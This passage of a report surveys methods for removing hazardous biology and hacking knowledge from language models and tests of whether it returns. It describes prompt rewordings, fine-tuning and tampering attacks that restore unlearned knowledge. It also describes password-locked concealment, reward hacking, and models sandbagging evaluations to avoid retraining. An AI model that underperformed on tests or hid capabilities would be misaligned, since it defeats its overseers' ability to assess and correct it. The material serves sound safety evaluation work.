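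Suppose each token had only two activations and the target c·u were (6, 8). A dangerous token at (1, −2) would contribute 5² + 10² = 125 to the loss. An update that moved it to (5, 6) would cut this to 1² + 2² = 5. If the same update also moved a harmless token from (3, 1) to (4, 3), the retain term would rise from 0 to 5. With α = 1, the total loss would fall from 125 to 10, so the update would be an improvement. With α = 100, the total would rise to 505, and the algorithm would have to find an update that changed the harmless token less.

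RMU takes little compute because it changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The researchers used biology papers and hacking-related passages as the dangerous text and Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They tested the result on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the score of a model with seven billion weights from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on a broad test of general knowledge.

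The model's general knowledge dropped only slightly, but its scores fell steeply in two subjects close to the target, introductory virology and computer security. Students and defenders need both subjects. The researchers did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to its general abilities.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain mathematically why RMU works. Pushing the activations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in each next token, so it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. On this account, RMU disrupts how the model uses its knowledge, but the knowledge may still be there. *The WMDP Benchmark* concedes that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it edits only three layers.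 Simple classifiers trained on the edited model's activations did barely better than chance at finding the right answers, but a more thorough search might do better.

### How unlearning can add a mask

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked inside unlearned models for signs of masking. For example, one neuron, a single unit in the network, might add 4 points to the model's score for "Ottawa" when someone asks for Canada's capital. Unlearning could reduce this contribution to zero, or it could leave that neuron alone and train another to subtract 4 points. The model would stop answering "Ottawa" either way, but in the second case the answer could return if later training weakened the masking neuron.

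To tell the two apart, Yang and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence on the right answer:

influence = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit change in activation)

A neuron's influence is positive if it supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. Researchers made models with three billion weights unlearn facts about celebrities until the models got every target question wrong, then compared the influences before and after. Erasing the facts should have shrunk the positive influences, but with most of the methods tested, including gradient ascent and RMU, the negative influences grew by much more than the positive ones shrank. The researchers call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

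These influence scores are estimates, because they assume that a small change in a neuron's activation predicts the effect of a large one. But the facts also came back, as expected if they had been masked. With some methods, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts restored more than half of the others. When Yang and colleagues penalized any growth in negative influence, far fewer facts returned.

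Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that knowledge also survives because the algorithm that adjusts the weights can only find parts of the network that are active. In their account, once unlearning has made a harmful part inactive, the algorithm can no longer find it, so the part stays in the weights, where fine-tuning can reactivate it. They therefore keep training a copy of the model on the dangerous material, which reactivates those parts, and use the copy to work out what to erase. This made unlearning harder to reverse in models with up to one billion weights.

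Unlearning takes little compute compared with training a model, but it can noticeably damage knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Before unlearning, one of Yang and colleagues' models answered 89% of the questions about such knowledge. Afterwards, it answered between 58% and 82% with existing methods and 85% with theirs.

### Confining the capability to parts that can be cut out

Unlearning starts after training has spread a capability across the weights, whereas gradient routing lets developers choose in advance which weights will hold it. During training, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's errors. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed multiplying these gradients by masks that depend on the training text. A mask of 1 lets an adjustment through and a mask of 0 blocks it, so developers can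 let virology papers change only a chosen set of weights, then delete that set when training ends.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this to remove knowledge of biology from a model they trained on Wikipedia. They set aside a small group of weights in every layer. Training on articles labelled as biology could adjust only that group. For a sample of other articles, they switched the group off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. They trained on everything else normally, then set the group's weights to zero at the end.

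The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, they trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled stories have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly adjusts those weights. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about 5 or 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

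In July 2026, researchers from the company AE Studio and the AI developer Anthropic published a larger test, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). They added a small removable module to each layer of a model for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. From a single training run, a developer can make versions with any combination of these subjects, such as one with the virology module for virologists and one without it for the public. Leaving material out of the training data instead would require a separate run for each version.

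Roland and colleagues measured the remaining capability as the share of normal training that an ordinary model would need to predict text on the removed subject equally well. When they labelled only half the data, their method left 60%, while removing the labelled documents before training left 85%. Much of that 60% reflects ordinary English, which helps a model predict text on any subject, so it does not necessarily mean the removal was poor. The measure is useful for comparing methods but is weak evidence of whether someone could get dangerous help from the model.

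A developer who uses such modules has to delete them from any copy that an untrusted person could obtain. Roland and colleagues found that they could fully restore the capability, without any training, by gradually turning a switched-off module back up. Their largest model had five billion weights. They don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

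The same idea may help with habits a model learns through trial and error. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied it to reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In small test environments, the trained models showed no reward hacking once set up for use, even when the training mix had only one example that could not be gamed for every 16 others. Penalising the behaviour during training did not eliminate it in five of the environments. The researchers could not rule out that the examples that could not be gamed accounted for some of the improvement in useful performance.

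### Copying only the outputs into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights until the student gives each possible next token about the same probability as the teacher does. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why the student's starting weights matter. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until almost no difference remained. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, because its weights had kept some of its Korean. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the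 same outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model.

This suggests a practical method, which is to unlearn a capability in the usual way and then distil the result into a fresh model. The unlearned teacher may be hiding the capability, but the student sees only the teacher's outputs. It is expensive, because it amounts to training a new model. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of from nothing:

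starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, including its hidden knowledge. As α rises, the student keeps less of the teacher and needs more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80% as much computing power as that retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

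The student also copies the teacher's faults. In an arithmetic test meant to remove multiplication and division, the teacher made with RMU got only 62% of additions and subtractions right. Another unlearning method reached 80% and removed more of the ability to multiply and divide. Distilling the RMU teacher worked less well. The detailed experiments used models with about 100 million weights, so the cost and quality for a leading model are uncertain.

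### Leaving the material out of the training data

Data filtering avoids hidden remnants by keeping the material out of the training data. In the best-known public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered out biology documents that could bear on weapons.

Their filter first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. Documents with at least two of the terms could then go to a small classifier, which judged whether the content was really a concern. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

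The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder form of the WMDP biology test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

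Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. A user could supply a paper or let the model search for one online. This matters more if the user couldn't have understood the paper alone. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text blocked this use of the prompt, but no combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and a helpful text in the prompt.

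Filtering also removes harmless material. One classifier from this work caught 98% of the relevant documents, but Shilov and colleagues note that only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A looser filter would keep more ordinary biology but also miss more dangerous material.

Applying filtering to an existing model means training it again. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how developers can prepare for this by splitting the training data into parts and saving versions of the model during training, so that they can later restart from one that never saw the unwanted part. The survey credits such methods with "verifiable guarantees", but, for the reasons Yoon and colleagues give, a guarantee about particular documents doesn't extend to the capability.

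### Can anyone filter out a skill?

Filtering suits some kinds of knowledge well. A model can't deduce the result of a particular laboratory experiment from general principles, so it has to learn it from a document. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge like this, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which require no precise knowledge.

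Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it uses some specialised facts but also the ability to read code, find mistakes in it and test ideas, which any good programming model needs. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce this skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it was about to publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the model in the three-trillion-weight class. That is more than 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

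Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

One explanation is that the skill grew out of general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Another is that the model had learned about attacks before the filtering began. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training. If so, removing attack material from those stages would not have removed what the base had already learned. The result is therefore weak evidence about filtering from the start of training, which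 O'Brien and colleagues tested.

Roland and colleagues report some encouraging results. They compared filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, from 50 million to five billion weights, and found that the filtered models fell further behind on the excluded subject as size increased. But this gap is relative, so a large filtered model could still be more capable than a small unfiltered one. The gap was also measured by how well the models predicted text, which is a poor guide to whether a model could break into a computer.

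A cleaner test would be to train a leading model from scratch without attack material, keep its programming ability intact, and measure how well it could hack. That would be very expensive. Until someone does it, it is reasonable to expect that filtering can remove specific facts and techniques and make a model somewhat worse at a skill like hacking, but can't remove the skill without harming ordinary programming. Proud and Fram had the same problem on a small scale when their attempts to remove a model's Perl ability also damaged its Bash ability.

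### Deleting the model, and what a developer could honestly claim

Deleting every copy of the weights is the only method that is certain to remove the capability from the model. It costs almost nothing to carry out, but the developer loses all the model's useful skills and everything it spent on training. Proving that every copy is gone is a separate problem. Deletion also doesn't affect student models that the developer has already distilled from the original.

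A developer should claim no more than its removal method can support. For each method, the table gives wording that a developer could justify if it did the work well.

| Method | A claim the developer could honestly make |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | "The model declined these requests in our tests. It probably still has the capability." |
| Unlearning | "The model now does badly on these questions. We tried to bring the knowledge back in these ways, with these results." |
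| Removable parameters | "We directed this material into weights that we have deleted, and we estimate that this much leaked into the rest." |
| Distillation after unlearning | "We trained this model from new or heavily damaged weights, using a teacher that scored this low on the capability." |
| Data filtering | "We removed this kind of document before training began. Our filter missed about this share, and the model can still use such text if a user supplies it." |
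| Deletion | "We have deleted every copy we know of. These related models still exist." |

The claims for removable parameters, distillation and filtering depend on how the developer trained the model. An outsider with only the finished weights can check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts, but needs the training records to confirm that the developer trained it as described.

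## Testing whether a removed capability can be brought back

A verifier who has only the finished weights can still test them, by methods ranging from asking the model questions to retraining it. The table lists five kinds of test in rough order of strength. For each, it gives the strongest conclusion a verifier could draw if the capability does not appear, assuming nobody has arranged for the model to underperform.

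| Test | The most that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | The model does badly when someone asks directly, in this format. |
| Varied and persistent questioning | Users who try rewordings and known jailbreaks are unlikely to get much from it. |
| Open-ended tasks with tools and expert help | Skilled people with this equipment and this much time got no useful help from it. |
| Examination of internal activations | These instruments found no sign of the knowledge in the model's activity. |
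| Recovery tests by fine-tuning | Up to this amount of training, the model had no head start over a clean baseline. |

Failing any of the five tests is enough to refute a claim of removal, but a model that passes the last one can still fail the others. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained withstood long fine-tuning but could still use a dangerous text in the prompt.

### Benchmark questions

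Most studies of unlearning use the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, nearly twice the score from guessing. A model that knew no biology could therefore appear to have kept much of it. They made a harder version by dropping the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, they scored each possible answer separately so the model could not compare them.

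Low scores can mislead too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, and also had the models answer in their own words. A second model judged that 70% of the original model's replies contained the correct answer. The share fell to 16% after RMU, which scrambles activations on dangerous text, and to 38% after ELM, which trains a model to write about the subject as a novice would.

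After negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, the share was only 2%. But in the example Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model answered a question about viruses by repeating one meaningless fragment. They then compared NPO with RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The two treated models had similar multiple-choice scores, both on the dangerous subjects and on general knowledge, but on school mathematics problems the RMU model scored 90% and the NPO model scored zero. NPO had damaged the model's ability to write answers of any kind, and this damage barely affected its multiple-choice scores.

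The choice of questions matters as much as their format. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission and now has to remove their influence. If testers ask only the problems from that collection, a model that has learned to get them wrong will seem free of that influence, even if it still solves similar problems using what it learned from the solutions. Testers could miss a dangerous skill in the same way if their questions are too close to the texts used for unlearning.

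### Varied and persistent questioning

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models using reworded WMDP biology questions. They turned the questions into conversations and poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front. Hindi filler text before the question raised the score of a model treated with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%, not far below the untreated model's 66.5%. The same filler made little difference to the other methods. A tester probably could not have predicted this, so a verifier should be wary of any short list of rewordings.

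RMU held up in these tests, but its score was near chance partly because the model often failed to answer in the required form. Only 40% of its replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues counted the remaining replies as guesses, which gives an overall score of about 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. They also scored the model on which of the four letters it rated most likely, whatever it wrote. These scores closely tracked the ordinary ones, so the badly formatted replies probably hid little knowledge.

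A more demanding approach is to try many attacks and keep the highest score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) did this for five methods. Llama 3 scored almost the same on direct biology questions after RMU (25%) and after SimNPO (26%), a variant of NPO. Under the most successful attack, the RMU model reached only 28%, while the SimNPO model reached 60%, compared with 69% for the original model.

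That attack used the model's weights to search for a string of text that would draw out the answers. On Llama 3, attacks made only through conversation with the model recovered almost nothing in biology. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can therefore reasonably rely more on conversational tests, but only as long as nobody steals the weights.

RMU was robust on Llama 3, but it also made the model much worse at answering harmless questions. Diamant and colleagues had another AI model write 100 harmless biology questions close to the dangerous topics. The original model answered all of them correctly, while the RMU model answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. Its general-knowledge score also fell from 60% to 40%. The biology questions were probably easier than intended, since the original model scored much lower on WMDP itself, but that makes the RMU model's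 failure on them look worse. Another model, Zephyr-7B, kept almost all its general knowledge after RMU, and the strongest attack reached 36%, but the model still lost about half of the neighbouring biology.

Persistent testers can also give the model the answer by accident. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack because the prompts it generated kept including clues. One prompt included the fact that bacteria escape vaccines by changing their surface proteins, followed by a question about how bacteria escape vaccines.

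### Open-ended tasks with tools and expert help

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real biological risk may depend on abilities their multiple-choice questions don't measure, such as interpreting images and using tools. A more realistic test would give skilled people the model, software, reference texts and several days to complete a whole project. The published unlearning experiments described here don't include such a test, which is a serious gap because it would come closest to the harm that removal is supposed to prevent.

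The result would mean little without a comparison group, because experts may succeed without the model's help. Suppose 60 teams attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project, with 20 teams using each of three models. Twelve teams finish with the original model, five with the treated model, and five with a clean baseline, which is a model that never learned the subject. The treated model then seems to give no more help than the baseline. But with groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four or five teams, so the test could miss a moderate amount of remaining help.

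### Examination of internal activations

A tester with the weights can look for knowledge that the model doesn't express, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Jang and colleagues found, as *The WMDP Benchmark* had, that probes recovered nothing useful from RMU models. With ELM, the probes worked much better once the Hindi filler was in the prompt, so even the results of an internal test depend on the prompt.

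Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a probe's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Probes read activations, but knowledge can remain in the weights without showing up in the activations for the current prompt. Other researchers have used jailbreaks to extract answers from RMU models in which probes found nothing.

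Another approach compares the treated model with the original, weight by weight. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how much the model's error on a text depends on each weight:

sensitivity of a weight = average over texts of (change in error per unit change in the weight)²

They then calculate how far unlearning has shifted these sensitivities on three kinds of text: the dangerous subject, harmless material from the same field, and Wikipedia. On Llama 3.1, three of the twelve methods tested shifted the sensitivities by less than 1.5% on every kind of text, so those methods had hardly changed the model. RMU shifted them by 7.1% on the dangerous text and 0.2% on Wikipedia, but also by 6.0% on the harmless text from the same field. The margins of error for 7.1% and 6.0% overlap, so it isn't clear that RMU affected the dangerous text more than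 the harmless text. This measure is good for detecting methods that did almost nothing or did too much, but, as Ataee and Triantafillou stress, a large shift doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone.

### Recovering some facts by training on others

The most informative test is to try to bring the capability back. But if testers fine-tune the model on the removed facts, they may be teaching it those facts again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger found a way to avoid this problem.

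They began by defining removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the model would have read different texts. After complete removal, nobody could tell from its weights which of the two had happened.

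Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and used three unlearning methods to make Llama 3 forget them all. They then fine-tuned the treated model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning the date of one event doesn't tell the model the date of the next, so a large rise on the 157 must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They reported the result as a ratio:

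recovery rate = treated model's accuracy after fine-tuning ÷ original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left other abilities mostly intact. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that only guesses between four options would still score about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, guessing would count as a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. Subtracting 25% from both scores would lower an 88% recovery rate to 81%. Most of the knowledge had survived by either measure. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still cites the 88% figure as the problem to solve.

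The test gave a different result for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before removing them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. They ran the same test on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning taught it little about them. They suspect that facts added late are less deeply embedded and are easier to remove. If so, a developer that tests its removal method on a few invented facts it has just added to a model will overestimate how well the method works.

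The researchers also checked that the test could catch deliberate hiding. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. The test might still miss a method that hides each fact in a different place. More importantly, it works only for independent facts. Training a model on some programming tasks makes it better at others, so if a programming skill returns, the test cannot show whether it was hidden or newly taught.

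### How to read a recovery curve

For a skill, the tester needs a clean baseline. The tester fine-tunes it and the treated model on the same examples, measures both at intervals, and plots capability against training effort. The invented numbers below show the percentage of correct answers on a four-option test, on which the model scored 70% before treatment.

| Training examples | Clean baseline | Treated model A | Treated model B | Treated model C |
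|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 26 | 50 | 27 | 25 |
| 100 | 31 | 63 | 32 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 68 | 51 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 69 | 64 | 50 |

Before fine-tuning, the four models were indistinguishable. Model A then reached 50% after 10 examples, whereas the baseline needed 1,000, so Model A's weights must have kept much of the skill. Model B followed the baseline closely, which suggests that the skill was removed. The one-point gaps between them are well within the margin of error, which is about five percentage points for a score near 50% on 400 test questions.

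Model C needs ten times as many examples as the baseline. This does not show that the skill is gone, because a model that never learned it should not be so slow. The treatment may have damaged model C's ability to learn, or made it resist this particular kind of training. The skill may still be there, so the tester should try other training settings before drawing a conclusion.

Even the removal in model B would give little protection if the 1,000 examples were easy to obtain, because people could use them to teach the skill to any comparable model.

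Experiments with image models show why a tester needs a baseline. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes small networks that were treated to make them forget part of what they could recognise, such as a handwritten digit. When the researchers refitted only the last layer, the treated networks recognised the forgotten images 97 to 99% of the time. Networks retrained without those images reached about 95% in the same way, so the high score alone does not prove that the capability was hidden. Presumably, what the retrained networks had learned about other digits was enough to pick out the new one. A second test, which translated each network's activations into those of the original, separated the two groups much better. The retrained networks scored 59% on average, and the treated ones scored between 84% and 97%.

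Even then, the baseline is a range. On the second test, individual retrained networks scored from 47% to 71%, so a tester with only one of them could have misjudged a borderline case. Results also vary with the subject of the images. *UNO* (2025) compared treated image generators with retrained ones after 50 rounds of training. All the treated models brought back less of the forgotten material than the retrained ones when the images were handwritten digits, but all brought back more when they were photographs of faces.

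Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers often leave this comparison out. The well-known benchmark TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later papers use its questions without the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues advise readers to check exactly what any unlearning claim guarantees and which reference model it is based on. By that standard, a WMDP score alone measures suppression.

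### Which methods held up

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They used eight methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama 3 and saved versions at different stages. With one public model added, they had 65 models to test. They attacked each with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which changes a model's activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the best version from each of six of the eight methods, along with scores on a test of written answers, which identifies models that can no longer write sensibly.

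| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

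Every unlearning method that left the model useful failed against fine-tuning, which raised the score by more than 30 percentage points within 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised it by more than 25 points. Only TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning, mostly resisted, but its models could barely write fluently. Not crediting TAR for this seems right, since a developer could get the same safety by deleting the model.

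Representation rerouting shows the risk of testing only with prompts. It had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness before any attack, and the best prompt attack raised its score by only two points, so a verifier who only questioned the model would have ranked this method first.

Fine-tuning can also help estimate the danger from prompts that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, it recovered at least as much of the capability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the models. So a model that withstands serious fine-tuning will probably withstand new jailbreaks. But all 65 models came from the same original model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

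An attacker doesn't always need dangerous data to bring back a removed capability. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned treated models on three harmless tasks: mathematics problems, film reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the NPO model's score on dangerous biology from 36% to between 53% and 70%, while the RMU model stayed between 32% and 36%. Training on the dangerous subject itself raised the RMU model to 79% and the NPO model to 69%. Harmless training probably raised the NPO model's score because NPO had left the model barely able to write, and the training repaired its writing enough for the surviving knowledge to show in its answers.

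Fine-tuning on loosely related data can also bring back a removed capability. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one dangerous subject, such as biology, also restored knowledge of another, such as hacking, while samples related to neither subject failed to do so. Biology papers don't teach hacking, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights, perhaps behind a mask that covered both subjects. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the right control, which is to fine-tune a retrained model on the same harmless data and check that it does not recover the forgotten material.

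Newer methods are somewhat more resistant to recovery. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, fine-tuning restored less of the removed capability for most methods designed to anticipate it. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that removed more of the target material than each of seven rivals in one comparison, but it reports that this method is also vulnerable to fine-tuning on that material. Data filtering still has the strongest public result, from the 10,000-step tests by O'Brien and colleagues.

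### Where the tests are weak

A leading model has no clean baseline, because making one would mean repeating the whole training run without the dangerous material just to check a claim about the first model. Testers have to use substitutes. They can train small models with and without the material and assume that the pattern holds for large ones, or use an unrelated model that happens to lack the skill. If the unrelated model learns more slowly in general, the treated model will falsely appear to have a head start. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are the closest to a public matched pair, but they are small and reached only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions even without filtering. Deeb and Roger's test avoids most of the problem for independent facts, because a model without the knowledge should do little better than chance.

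Multiple-choice scores can be misleading in recovery tests too. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make dangerous knowledge harder to learn, but the models' scores on multiple-choice biology questions often rose. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models got better at exploiting cues in the questions. A recovery curve based on such questions could therefore rise without any useful skill returning.

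A tester may also stop too soon. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that researchers had treated to stop it from giving deceptive answers. After they retrained it on ten deceptive examples, it still gave such answers only 2 to 3% of the time, but after 25 examples it gave them 88% of the time. Deeb and Roger tested representation noising, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. They tried many training settings and found some that restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

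Real attackers can train for longer than testers do. The longest fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end AI chips, which a small company could afford to repeat every day for months. A developer can also train a model specifically to pass the test. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes slow relearning as a measure of good unlearning, and its method aims to maximise that delay. This is reasonable if the goal is to hinder attackers, but Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time is a poor guide to removal when a method is designed to slow fine-tuning. A verifier should therefore choose some of the training settings in secret and always report the effort the attack took alongside the score.

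The last difficulty is that a successful recovery test recreates the capability the developer promised to destroy. An OPCW inspector who confirms that a sample contains sarin has only a few millilitres of it in a laboratory, but a tester who restores a model's ability to help with a biological weapon has a file that anyone could copy. The tester may also have had to collect dangerous documents to make that file.

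Researchers mostly avoid this by using harmless proxies. Experts wrote the WMDP questions to be safe to publish. Some researchers instead remove a harmless skill, as Proud and Fram did with Perl, and assume that the method would work equally well on a dangerous one. Both approaches are sensible for comparing methods, but they are weaker evidence about a particular model, because a treatment could remove the published proxy knowledge and leave the practical steps that were too dangerous to include in a test.

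Even checking the harmless proxy questions takes scarce expertise. Diamant and colleagues had a human expert review their cybersecurity questions, but used only AI models to judge the biology ones because a proper review would have taken too much of highly specialised biologists' time. To check a claim about a leading model, a verifier would probably need a small group of cleared experts to run some tests on the dangerous subject itself, using isolated computers, and delete the restored copies of the model afterwards. The public would have to trust the group's summary, because the questions would be too dangerous to publish.

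## Testing when someone may be concealing the capability

A developer could pass a question-and-answer test by training its model to answer badly unless the user supplies a secret password. It could then certify the model as safe and keep the capability for itself or for chosen customers. Volkswagen cheated similarly with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

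A model might also underperform on tests without its developer intending it. Researchers call this sandbagging, a term from sport for playing below one's ability to gain an advantage later. A capable model could infer that a high score would lead its developer to retrain or restrict it, and score low to avoid that.

### Telling concealment from honest failure

A low score may also mean that the model really lacks the skill, and even a hidden skill may have been hidden by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that shallow unlearning can teach a model to underperform when the developer meant to remove the skill. The developer could then claim in good faith, but wrongly, that the skill was gone.

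The model's answers alone rarely show whether the developer or the model itself is concealing the capability. The best evidence against a developer would be outside the model, such as training data that pairs a trigger with good answers, or a customer who gets much better results than the testers do. A model sandbagging on its own would leave no such records, but its score should change with cues about whether it is being tested and why.

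*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to look for that change. The researchers give a model harmless tasks in two forms, one plain and one with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that lacks a skill should score about the same on both. If a model scored 60% on 400 plain questions and 35% on the same questions with the note, chance could not explain the gap. To check the method, the researchers instruct a model to underperform covertly on such evaluations.

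This comparison can reveal a tendency to underperform, but harmless tasks don't show which dangerous skills a model has. Dangerous questions would be hard to use instead, because a question about growing a pathogen looks like a dangerous-capability test even without the note. The comparison would also miss a capability that a developer has locked behind a password, since the note doesn't affect the lock.

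Capable models can underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to hit a chosen score on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models do this unprompted. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models told to do badly on multiple-choice tests drift towards particular answer positions, which may be a sign of deliberate underperformance. It warns against relying on this sign alone, and a model that is honestly guessing may also favour a position.

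### Why more questions do not find a secret trigger

Random sampling works for shells because every fake is somewhere in the depot, so an inspector who opens enough shells will reach one. Suppose instead that a model answers weapons questions well only when the prompt contains a password of 12 random lower-case letters. There are 26¹² possible passwords, or about 95 million billion. A tester who tried a billion of them would have this chance of finding the right one:

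10⁹ / 26¹² ≈ 1 in 95 million

At a million attempts per second, it would take about 2,900 years to reach a 95% chance.

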